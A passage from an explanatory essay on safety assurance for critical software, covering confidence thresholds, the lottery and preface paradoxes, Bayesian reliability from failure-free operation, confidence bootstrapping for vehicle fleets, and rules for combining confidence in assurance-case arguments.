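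A safety case states its use and environment, so the assessor of a reactor's shutdown system, unlike the laboratory, knows the possible consequences at least roughly, and "accept" has a definite meaning. Jeffrey's point applies more strongly when a manufacturer sells the same certified component to a waterworks and a refinery. Knowing that an assessor is 97% sure the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, and the reasons for the remaining 3% doubt, would help both buyers more than knowing that somebody accepted the claim.

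Dividing the work as Jeffrey suggests also helps even when there is only one reactor. Suppose an assessor is 99.5% sure of the top claim but reports 98% to be on the safe side. The regulator, whose 99% threshold already allows for the consequences of a mistake, then rejects a plant it should have licensed. If the assessor reports 99.5% and the regulator chooses the threshold, caution is applied only once, and the public can see who was responsible for it.

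Rudner is right, though, about the many small judgements behind the probability. Suppose one result out of 5,000 tests looks wrong, and the testers suspect the recording equipment. Someone has to decide how long to investigate before writing "equipment fault" in the log. In principle the assessor could attach a probability to that explanation and to hundreds of others like it, but in practice they will simply close most of these questions. They should take much longer to close them if the software protects a reactor than if it raises a car park barrier. The regulator therefore needs to tell the assessor what is at stake before the assessment begins.

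In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of her argument concerns the form in which advisers must report their results. For instance, an assessor who has to report confidence as low, medium or high must decide where to put a borderline case, which means deciding which error would be worse.

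### One threshold for every claim

A regulator might try to avoid arguments about the consequences of a wrong decision by accepting any claim whose probability exceeds a fixed figure. Philosophers have studied a similar rule for belief, the Lockean thesis, under which it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, lists the lottery and preface paradoxes among the leading objections.

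In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If we accept every claim that is more than 99% likely to be true, we must accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which we know is false.

Engineers can face the same problem. Suppose a manufacturer delivers 1,000 pumps and then discovers that exactly one has a cracked casing, but nobody can tell which. The operator gains £1,000 from using a sound pump and loses £100,000 from using the cracked one, so the confidence required to use a pump is 99.01%. Confidence that any given pump is sound is 99.9%, so the operator should use them all, for a total gain of £999,000 and a total loss of £100,000. But an operator who kept no spare, believing that every pump was sound, would be acting on a claim with a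 probability of zero. The threshold formula gives sensible answers here as long as the operator applies it to the claim on which each action depends.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has good reasons for every statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true. Makinson tentatively suggests that each belief is rational but the whole collection is not.

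A long safety case resembles the book. Suppose a case contains 500 independent claims and an assessor is 99% sure of each one. The probability that all 500 are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, which is about 0.7%. The assessor has accepted every claim and should be almost certain that at least one of them is false. To be 99% sure of all 500 together, the assessor would need about 99.998% confidence in each. (If the same mistake could falsify many claims at once, they are not independent, and the probability that all are true can be much higher.)

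Accepting every claim that meets a fixed confidence threshold can cause problems with only two claims. Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* gives the example of a 90% threshold and two independent claims at 94%. Each claim passes, but the probability that both are true is about 88%, so the combined claim fails. With 22 independent claims at 90%, the probability that at least one is false also reaches 90%, so an assessor who followed the rule would accept all 22 claims and also accept that at least one of them is false.

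The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that an author who believes every statement in a book should also believe that the book has no errors. Dellsén reports David Christensen's reply that this might lead the author to some odd beliefs. For example, an author who thinks that anyone who writes a perfect book will win a prize and spend the money on a sports car should expect to be driving one soon. The manager of a plant with 500 accepted safety claims could similarly see no need to budget for correcting mistakes.

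Others give up the rule that someone who accepts two claims must also accept the combined claim that both are true. Silva finds this attractive because each additional uncertain claim adds a chance of error, and Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, also treats the rule as unreliable for uncertain inferences. But a safety case must combine claims, so the assessor has to keep track of the accumulating doubt, which a fixed confidence threshold for each claim hides.

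### Believing a claim and accepting it

The operator who uses all 1,000 pumps doesn't believe that they are all sound. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance, from *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), helps to describe what the operator is doing. To believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. People can't simply choose their beliefs, but they can choose what to accept. Cohen applies the distinction to juries, asking whether a verdict should express what the jurors believe or what they accept.

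Dellsén describes a defence lawyer who accepts that a client is innocent while working on the case, but would not have accepted it when deciding whether to take the case. Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* gives the example of the captain of an American football defence, who must position the team before the other side moves. The captain accepts that the opponents will run up the middle because that is the most likely play, without being at all sure that they will.

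A regulator who licenses a shutdown system is in much the same position as the captain. The regulator accepts that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and uses this as a premise in licensing the plant, even if some doubt remains. The regulator may also be right to refuse a licence when the engineer who wrote the software feels certain that it works, because nobody can show that the tested version is the one in the plant.

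Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. The reactor's evacuation planners should not treat the shutdown system's reliability as a reason to have no plan, even though the regulator relied on it to license the plant, because their plan is for when the shutdown fails. Anyone who wants to reuse an accepted claim for a new purpose should check whether the confidence behind it is high enough for that purpose, which has its own *L* and *B*.

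The distinction also makes the preface paradox less troubling. Cohen thought that the claims a person accepts must be consistent, so, as Dellsén points out, he had to deny that an author could rationally admit to a mistake somewhere in their book. This would be a bad rule for safety, because an operator ought to expect mistakes in a 500-claim case and keep looking for them. Dellsén requires consistency only among the claims that someone accepts to explain a particular thing. An operator could similarly rely on the case when running the plant but treat every claim in it as open to question during an audit.

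### Who bears the risk

The threshold formula minimises expected loss if a forgone benefit counts as a loss. One objection is that it ignores whether the same people receive the benefit and bear the loss. Here the plant's owners receive the £10 million, while the neighbours would bear most of the £1 billion loss.

Part of this complaint is about who does the calculation. If the owners would have to pay only the first £100 million of any damage, the confidence they require for their own sake is 90.9%, while the confidence required when everyone's losses are counted is 99.01%. A defender of expected value can reply that *L* must include all the harm, whoever suffers it, and that the owners should not decide. That reply seems right, but it answers only this part of the complaint.

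It doesn't deal with plant C. Suppose the nearest neighbour would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if a shutdown failed. With one demand a year, the neighbour's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 if the safety claim is true, which is HSE's limit for the public, and 1 in 2,000 if the claim is false. The plant's earnings exceed the expected harm in both cases, so the formula would let the owners expose the neighbour to five times the limit. A defender of expected value could give extra weight to harm that falls on people who don't share the benefit. At plant C, the harm would need to count double before the calculation treated a false claim as a net loss. But no calculation can determine the right weight, and a limit on the risk to any one person protects the neighbour more openly. The expected loss can then be used to choose among the options that meet the limit.

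### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Money is a poor measure of very large losses. Jeffrey observes that someone who thinks a claim is four times as likely to be true as false should be glad to bet $1 on it at even odds, but would be unwise to bet $1,000 if they have moderate means. Similarly, an accident that destroys a region may be more than 100 times as bad as one that costs a hundredth as much to clean up. An expected-value calculation can account for this by measuring how bad the outcomes are instead of what they cost. If a £100 billion accident is ten times as bad as we would estimate from its cost, the confidence required rises from 99.99% to 99.999%.

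Averages also seem more relevant to pumps than to reactors, because the pump operator will see one failure and 999 successes, while a reactor's owner will see either no accident or a disaster. A regulator, however, makes many decisions about many plants, and minimising the expected loss in each will tend to keep the total loss low. This reasoning fails when one loss would be so great that nothing afterwards could make up for it. Even then, consistency is a reason to minimise expected loss. A regulator who requires £50 million of spending to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster at one plant, but only £1 million to remove the same chance of the same disaster at another, could prevent more harm with the same money.

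Irreversible harm is a separate concern, because a regulator who rejects a plant this year can accept it next year, but nobody can undo a meltdown. To account for this in the expected value, *L* should include everything that people lose for as long as the damage lasts. The option to wait also raises the confidence required, as it did when a perfect check was worth up to £5 million. Rejection can be irreversible too, for instance if people die at an older and more dangerous plant in the meantime.

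If a loss is treated as infinitely bad, the formula requires 100% confidence, which nobody can have. It also rules out the alternatives, since almost any course of action carries some remote chance of catastrophe. Enormous benefits cause the opposite problem, because even a tiny probability of gaining them can be enough to justify acting. Jeffrey finds this reasoning in Pascal's wager. A company could use it to defend a badly tested plant by exaggerating the good that the plant would do. The figures for *L* and *B* therefore need as much scrutiny as the figure for confidence.

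### Probabilities too uncertain to state

Many statisticians hold that there is sometimes no good basis for assigning a probability to a hypothesis. One alternative is Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. To use it, a regulator must know how well a test performs on good and bad systems, but doesn't need to know how common bad systems are.

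Suppose a bad system does £1 billion of harm, a good one brings £10 million of benefit, and an analysis detects 90% of bad systems without ever raising a false alarm. If a regulator accepts every system that passes, the expected loss from a bad system is £100 million, because one in ten gets through. If the regulator rejects everything, the most that can be lost is the £10 million benefit of a good system. Rejecting everything is therefore the minimax choice between these two policies. It would still be the minimax choice if 99.9% of systems were known to be good, even though accepting those that pass would then have an expected loss of only £100,000.

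Jeffrey calls minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism. Wald compared it to a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities that will hurt the player most, and Jeffrey objects that nature does not set probabilities according to what we fear. He accepts that the greatest possible caution is sometimes appropriate, but admits that nobody has explained how to tell when.

A defender of expected value can also point out that the regulator needs to know only whether confidence is above the threshold, not its exact value. If the threshold is 99%, the regulator can accept the case when the assessor puts confidence between 99.5% and 99.9%, and should reject it when the range is 90% to 98%. Calculating the threshold can also show that the required confidence is unattainable. A loss of £100 billion requires doubt below 1 in 10,000, but Ord and colleagues put the chance of error in even a simple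 calculation at about 1 in 1,000. If an error in one unchecked calculation would make the top claim false, no assessor could honestly report enough confidence.

A range from 97% to 99.9% includes the threshold, so the regulator can't decide from the formula alone. It can ask for more evidence or change what it is asked to accept. For example, a trial at low power might reduce the possible loss to £50 million and the benefit to £2 million. The threshold for the trial is about 96%, which is below the whole range, so the regulator can allow the trial and learn from how the system performs.

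## What failure-free operation adds to confidence

If the trial at low power goes well, the regulator should become more confident in the shutdown system. How much more confident depends on the length of the trial and on what the assessor had reason to believe before it began.

### The limits of testing

Testing works well for modest targets. According to the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, 4,602 demands in a row without a failure support 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000, if the demands are random and the oracle is perfect. Engineers at Sizewell B ran extensive tests with realistic demands after the reactor had its licence, and the results supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

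Airliners have a much stricter target. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the target is roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

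Suppose engineers test a system for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it. Bloomfield and Rushby, citing a 1993 article by Littlewood and Strigini, give it about a 50% chance of surviving another *n* hours. More generally, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, then

P(no failure in the next *m* hours) = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

To be 99% confident that a system will run for the next 1,000 hours without failing, engineers would need 99,000 hours of failure-free testing. A failure-free record is such weak evidence about the future because a system that fails once every *n* hours on average would still get through an *n*-hour test without failing 37% of the time.

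A billion hours is about 115,000 years. Engineers testing 1,000 copies at once would still need more than a century, and if they saw no failures, they would have only an even chance of another billion hours without one. Butler and Finelli also argued in 1993 that measuring such low failure rates in life-critical software is infeasible.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a type of self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers.

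### What prior confidence adds

Engineers usually do know something else about a system. They have reviewed the design, analysed the code and perhaps proved parts of it correct. This may give an assessor some confidence, α, that the software has no dangerous design faults at all. If it does have faults, let *q* be its pfd. Leaving physical breakdowns aside, fault-free software never fails, so

P(survive *n* demands) = α + (1 − α) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

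If the assessor is unsure of *q*, the last factor becomes an average over the possible values of *q*. That term shrinks as *n* grows, but α stays the same. An assessor who is 90% sure that the software is fault-free can therefore be at least 90% sure that it will survive any number of demands.

A record of safe operation raises this figure further. After *n* demands without failure, the chance of surviving another *m* is

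[α + (1 − α) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [α + (1 − α) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

To use this formula, the assessor needs a value for *q*, or a full set of beliefs about it, and few assessors could defend either. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as a value for α. The next step is to find the least favourable prior, which is the spread of initial beliefs that fits those statements and gives the worst prediction after the evidence is taken into account.

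Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a system is fault-free, it has survived 1,000 demands, and the question is whether it will survive 1,000 more. The least favourable value of *q* comes from a compromise:

1. If *q* were 1 in 10, the first 1,000 demands would almost certainly have exposed the faults, so this possibility no longer matters.
2. If *q* were 1 in a million, the system would probably survive the next 1,000 demands too.
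3. The worst value lies between these, at about 1 in 1,400. A system that bad has a 49% chance of surviving the first 1,000 demands and a 51% chance of failing during the next 1,000.

With that value, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands is 97.4%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed this method, and the worst case does put all the belief in faulty versions on a single value of *q*. For long records, the result depends only on α and on the ratio of future to past operation:

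| Future operation compared with past | No other information | 50% sure of no faults | 90% sure of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 5 times as long | 16.7% | 65.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 times as long | 9.1% | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 times as long | 1.0% | 51.6% | 90.5% |

Safe operation also greatly improves the worst-case bound for a single demand. An assessor who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.0005, and specifies nothing else about it, starts with a bound of about 0.0105, because the system might always fail. One success rules that out and lowers the bound to about 0.003. Bishop and colleagues calculated in 2011 that 50 successes lower it to 0.000573. No number of successes can lower it below 0.0005 unless the assessor also gives some probability to lower pfd values, for example by allowing that the software may be fault-free.

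For the self-driving car, an analysis by Zhao and colleagues reduced the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. But the reduction applies only if the assessor is 90% confident before the road tests that the car is a hundred times safer than the target, which is a strong assumption about a new machine.

The bottom row of the table shows how heavily long-range predictions rely on the prior. When the future is 100 times as long as the past, the record adds only half a percentage point to the 90% the assessor started with. If that 90% is wrong, the prediction will be wrong too. Bishop and colleagues mention two expensively developed systems whose engineers were badly wrong. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

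Even well-founded 90% confidence that software has no faults may not be enough. Rushby points out that if a regulator certifies ten aircraft types at that level, it should expect one of them to have faults. To be confident about that type, the regulator has to rely on the other term in the survival formula, which requires evidence that even the faulty software will rarely fail.

### One demand and a lifetime

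The mean pfd gives the chance of failure on the next demand but not the chance of surviving a lifetime of demands, and the difference can be large.

Suppose one system has a pfd of exactly 0.001. Another has a 99.9% chance of being perfect and a 0.1% chance of failing every time. Both have a mean pfd of 0.001, but their chances of surviving 1,000 demands are

- known pfd of 0.001: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37
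- perfect or useless: 0.999

The system with the known pfd is equally likely to fail on every demand, while the perfect-or-useless system will never fail if it works on the first. If a failure does £1 billion of harm and closes the plant for good, the expected loss over 1,000 demands is about £632 million for the system with the known pfd and £1 million for the perfect-or-useless system. If the plant kept running after each failure, both systems would average one failure in 1,000 demands, but the perfect-or-useless system would have either none or 1,000.

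For the same reason, an assessor shouldn't use the worst-case bound for one demand to calculate the risk over many demands. For someone who is 99% sure of a pfd below 1 in 10,000, that bound is 0.0101. Treating it as the true pfd gives a chance of about 1 in 25,000 of surviving 1,000 demands. The actual worst-case chance of surviving them is 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. This error is cautious, but it could lead a regulator to reject a good system.

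Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the worst-case chance of surviving future demands. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, record and statistical model. An assessor who changes any of these has to find the least favourable prior again.

They also show how much more testing is needed when the assessor assumes less about the shape of the prior. If every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 successes give 99% confidence in the next 46 demands, 90% in the next 500 or 82% in the next 1,000. If the assessor says only how much of that belief falls below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the same three predictions about the same system need between about 47,000 and 52,000 successes, more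 than ten times as many. An assessor can justify avoiding much of this extra testing with good evidence for the shape of the prior, but not by choosing a shape because it makes the mathematics easy.

### Starting on a small scale

When a new airliner enters service, people need assurance only for the first few aircraft over the first few months, not for the next billion hours. After those months, there will be more evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's 2022 proposal, confidence bootstrapping, turns this common practice into a calculation.

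The decision-maker chooses an acceptable chance of a mishap, such as 5%. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the chance of a mishap stays below that limit. If the assessor is about 92% sure the system is fault-free, the horizon for 95% confidence is five times the operation so far. A fleet of fixed size that has run safely for two months can therefore run for another ten months, and its horizon keeps growing as long as nothing goes wrong.

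Rushby applies the same idea to aircraft. An aircraft might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when he wrote. If each stage is ten times as long as all the flying before it, five stages take the total from 1,000 flights past 160 million. With 90% prior confidence, the worst-case chance of a failure is about 7% in each stage. This worst case doesn't fall as the record grows, because the stages grow at the same rate. But the stages can't all reach it, since the chance of any failure over the whole life is at most 10%.

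A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. Total operation then increases with the square of time, so six times the operation takes only √6, or about 2.45, times as long. After a year without mishaps, the horizon is about 1.45 years, instead of the five years for a fleet of constant size.

A sudden expansion has a larger effect. In one example, a company runs five autonomous vehicles for 24 months in a restricted environment such as a mine, a total of 120 vehicle-months. This gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the five vehicles. If the company then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. An operator can use such calculations to slow an expansion before the fleet grows larger than the evidence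 supports.

### Who carries the early risk

Starting with a small deployment exposes fewer people to a bad system, but it doesn't make the system any safer for its first users.

In Strigini's airliner example, where one new model in ten has an accident probability of 1 in 100 per flight, a passenger on the first flight accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is HSE's upper limit for a worker over a whole year. Once other passengers have taken 1,000 flights without an accident, the model is almost certainly one of the good ones, and the risk on the next flight is about 1 in 7 million.

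There is about a 10% chance of an accident during those first 1,000 flights. If test crews make the flights, they have agreed to that risk and know roughly what it involves, but most people who share a road with an experimental car haven't agreed to the risk they face. Like the neighbour of plant C, they need a limit on the risk to each person as well as on the total risk. Backup claims also help the people exposed first.

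The choice of risk measure also affects who gets protection. Bishop and colleagues' method limits the chance of even one mishap. They suggest this suits a public authority that wants to avoid harm, or a manufacturer that fears one early accident would drive customers away. A company that expects to pay compensation after each accident may care more about the number of accidents, which requires a different calculation.

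### When the system or its surroundings change

All these predictions assume that future demands resemble past ones and that the system stays the same. A summer of safe driving is little evidence that a car can drive safely on ice. A software update may introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. Bishop and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for a vehicle in a mine, whose owner avoids changing anything critical, but not for consumer cars with frequent updates.

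If the developer can show that a change has made the system no less safe, the old record still counts, and any error from using it is on the cautious side. Usually the developer can only show that this is probable. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through the example of an autonomous vehicle moving to a new operating context. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle and gives 90% weight to the new context being no worse than the old one, because the new context contains fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context, the conservative confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it to 89.9%. Beyond that, more evidence from the old context adds very little, because the remaining doubt is largely about how well that evidence carries over.

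The calculations also assume that demands have independent outcomes. Suppose a system has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, but its failures come in bursts of ten. A burst then starts only about once in 10,000 demands, so the system has about a 61% chance of getting through 5,000 demands without a failure, compared with less than 1% if its failures were independent. A very long run of successes can therefore be stronger evidence for a slightly worse system with clustered failures than for a slightly better one with scattered failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the assessor can't rule out such dependence, further successes can eventually lower the worst-case confidence.

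Records that lack detail cause a different problem. A safety monitor in a self-driving car can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, but a log may record only that it made a mistake. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data, even when they try to use it cautiously.

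### After a failure

In the simplest version of confidence bootstrapping, one mishap destroys all confidence in future operation, because it proves that the system has a fault and the assessor has said nothing about how bad a faulty system could be. Bishop and colleagues defend this for early operation. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning. But a large fleet that exactly meets its target will eventually have an accident, and the method can't distinguish that accident from evidence that the system is dangerous.

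Salako and Muhammad's 2025 solution can handle failures if the assessor divides the possible pfds into at least three ranges and gives a probability for each. With only two ranges, the worst-case chance of surviving future demands stays at zero after a failure, however many successes follow. They argue that this isn't too cautious, because the assessor has stated no belief that would rule out a nearly useless system. Their argument is mathematically correct, but an assessor who has watched a million successes knows more than those two probabilities express, and should state that extra knowledge too.

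A developer who finds and repairs the fault may want to restart the count from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing. If every pfd was equally likely beforehand, 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be free of failures requires 4,602 demands with no failures, or 9,229 if one of them failed. Restarting the count would require only another 4,602 after the repair, so a developer who kept repairing and restarting could eventually pass by luck.

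Repairs can still make a system safer. Rushby describes a model by Bishop in which finding and correcting faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears. He thinks this helps explain the success of aircraft certification, since airlines report incidents promptly and regulators can order corrections or ground a fleet. Bishop and colleagues warn that the same may not hold for machine learning, where an attempted repair could move the pfd up and down without lasting improvement.

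## Judging the argument by calculation and by challenge

To predict years of safe operation from a short record, an assessor needs a starting figure, such as 90% confidence that the software has no faults. That figure has to come from the safety case, which may contain hundreds of claims. The assessor can give each piece of evidence a probability and calculate upwards to the top claim. Alternatively, the assessor can look for mistakes in the argument until no serious objection remains, and only then decide how confident to be.

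### From the evidence to the top claim

The calculation starts at the bottom of the case, where evidence supports a claim. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) divide this support into two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about what the testers measured, such as "the tests covered the code to the required level." That claim then supports a more useful one, such as "the program contains no unreachable code," which matters because a fault could activate code that should never run. The assessor estimates how probable the useful claim is, given the measured one.

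Further up the argument, the assessor combines the confidence figures at each step of reasoning. In one example, the assessor is 80% sure of a subclaim and 90% sure of the side claim, which states the conditions for the reasoning to work. The assessor also applies a factor of 0.95 because the reasoning is not quite conclusive. Confidence in the parent claim is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4%.

Most cases also contain steps with several subclaims. If the parent claim needs all of them to be true, and they are independent, the product rule gives

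confidence in parent = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

where each *c* is the confidence in one subclaim. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't need independence. The parent claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false, and the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances. So if each *d* is the doubt about one subclaim,

doubt in parent ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

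With 99% confidence in each of twenty claims, the product rule gives 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts twenty doubts of 1% from 100%, which gives 80%. The results are close because the doubts are small. They differ more in an example from *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), which has five subclaims and a side claim at 90% each. There the product rule gives 53% and the sum of doubts gives 40%.

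Confidence falls quickly as an argument gets taller. Suppose every claim rests on three subclaims and a side claim, and the assessor is 99% sure of everything at the bottom:

| Levels of reasoning | Claims at the bottom | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 16 | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 64 | 53% | 36% |
| 4 | 256 | 8% | 0% |

This is the preface paradox again, with good support for every claim and very little for all of them together.

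### Higher confidence from a weaker case

Under both rules, the calculated confidence depends only on the figures at the bottom of the case. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, deleting any part of the argument therefore raises the result, unless the deleted part was certain. Deleting ten of the twenty claims raises it from 82% to 90%. In the case for the shutdown system, the developer could raise the calculated confidence by deleting the claim that the oracle was sound, although a reader would then have less reason to believe the test results.

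Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the remaining subclaims would no longer guarantee the parent claim, so the developer would have to change the argument to repair the gap. That is a good reason for a reviewer to reject the shortened case, but it is based on logic and contradicts the result of the calculation.

The rules can also penalise useful work. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airliner software, developers of the more critical software write detailed low-level requirements as well as high-level ones. They check the code against the low-level requirements, and the low-level requirements against the high-level ones. For less critical software, they can check the code directly against the high-level requirements. The extra layer adds claims, so it lowers the calculated confidence if the assessor gives every step the same figure. But two short steps may be much easier to check than one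 long one. An assessor might be 99% sure of each short step, and so about 98% sure of both, but only 90% sure of the long step. The rules give a sensible answer only if the assessor's figures reflect this difference.

### Graydon and Holloway's altered examples

Other researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a study of 12 such methods. Most used either Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false. Graydon and Holloway took the worked examples from the original papers, changed some of the details and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found that every method could give implausible results. They also had little success in reproducing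 some of the original examples, according to Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*

In one example that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, the claim that a system is safe rests on the elimination of two hazards and on the completeness of the hazard list. The original assessor was 85% sure that the list was complete, and the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway changed the 85% to 99.9%, the result rose only to 90.0%, and when they changed it to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%. The method would therefore have given nearly the same confidence in safety even if the assessor had been almost certain that the engineers had missed a hazard.

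Other alterations exposed a problem with averages. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of 19 of a parent claim's 20 subclaims and 1% sure of the other. The average is 94%, but giving a regulator that figure would be dangerous if the weak subclaim is that the shutdown software's output goes to the right terminals.

An average also depends on how the developer divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Methods similar to the product rule had the opposite weakness, because one slightly doubtful subclaim, or a larger number of them, sharply reduced the result.

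Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. The two researchers chose their alterations to expose failures, so their study doesn't show how often the methods would mislead an honest assessor. But a developer who needs a higher score has a reason to look for the same alterations.

### Different rules for different subclaims

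The method that Bloomfield and Rushby published in December 2025 starts from the reason why a claim has several subclaims. Their worked example is the claim that a program has no unreachable code. Testing makes the assessor 95% sure of this. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, makes the assessor 90% sure. The product rule would give 85.5%, as though a second check had made the claim less likely. But the claim can be false only if both methods are wrong, so the calculation should be:

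1. The doubts are 5% and 10%.
2. If the methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.
3. Confidence in the claim is therefore 99.5%.
4. The assessor is only 90% sure of the side claim that the methods are diverse and independent. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 89.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby call these subclaims diverse. Partitioned subclaims each deal with a separate part of the possible problems, such as one hazard or one component, and the assessor averages their figures, weighted by the importance of each part. In a containment case, one subclaim covers everything the others cover, so the assessor uses the highest figure. Cumulative subclaims build on one another. For example, inspectors must find a leak before a crew can repair it, so the assessor multiplies the chance of finding it by the chance of repairing it once found.

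Their summary applies all these rules to three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims support the parent | Calculation | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse and independent | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |
| Contained | highest of the three | at least 90% |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | weighted average | 86.5% |
| Cumulative, with 89% for the second given the first and 95% for the third given both | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
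| All needed, and independent | product rule | 61.2% |
| All needed, with any dependence | sum of doubts | at least 55% |

In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the sum of doubts and the product, here 55% and 61.2%. They now think the right figure could be far higher, depending on the argument. They no longer recommend either of these older rules for general use because the results are very low, keep falling towards the top of the case and hardly depend on how the argument works. They still multiply for cumulative subclaims, and suggest using both rules to give warning, since a low result can draw attention to a weak subclaim.

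The new method only partly solves the old problem. In the example of the unreachable code, the final 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so a developer could still raise the result by deleting the static analysis. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to assuming that the program has unreachable code whenever the two methods are not independent. But testing would still support the claim even when they aren't independent. If the assessor uses 99.5% when the methods are independent and 95% when they aren't, the result is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%, so adding the static analysis raises the result above the 95% from testing alone.

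The weighted average also needs care. In another of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% sure of the corresponding subclaims, so the weighted average is 90.5%. If the parent claim is that the system controls every hazard, confidence in it can't be higher than 80%, because it is false whenever the weakest subclaim is false. If the weights are the chances of each hazard arising next, the 90.5% is still useful as the confidence in a weaker claim, that the system will control whichever hazard arises next.

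### The reply to the critique

Bloomfield and Rushby think most of the implausible results arise from calculating confidence in arguments that nobody has checked for soundness. In their approach, reviewers have to accept the logic of the case before anyone calculates confidence. Reviewers would reject a case with a 1% subclaim or a 0.01% hazard list, so they would never reach the calculation. For the hazard lists at 85% and 99.9%, Bloomfield and Rushby's method gives 76.5% and 89.9%, a much more believable difference. They consider the example with ten smaller subclaims contrived. They argue that if a developer divides one test campaign into ten, each part gives less confidence than the whole, so the average should not change wildly.

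This reply deals with the extreme examples but is less convincing for a moderately weak subclaim. Suppose the reviewers accept all 20 subclaims as true, but are 99% sure of 19 and only 70% sure of the other. The average is still about 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the individual figures to reveal the weak subclaim, but a manager who sees only the figure for the top claim will miss it. Splitting a subclaim is also safe only if the assessor lowers the figures for the parts, and a developer who wants a good score has no incentive to suggest that.

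### Soundness and the weight of evidence

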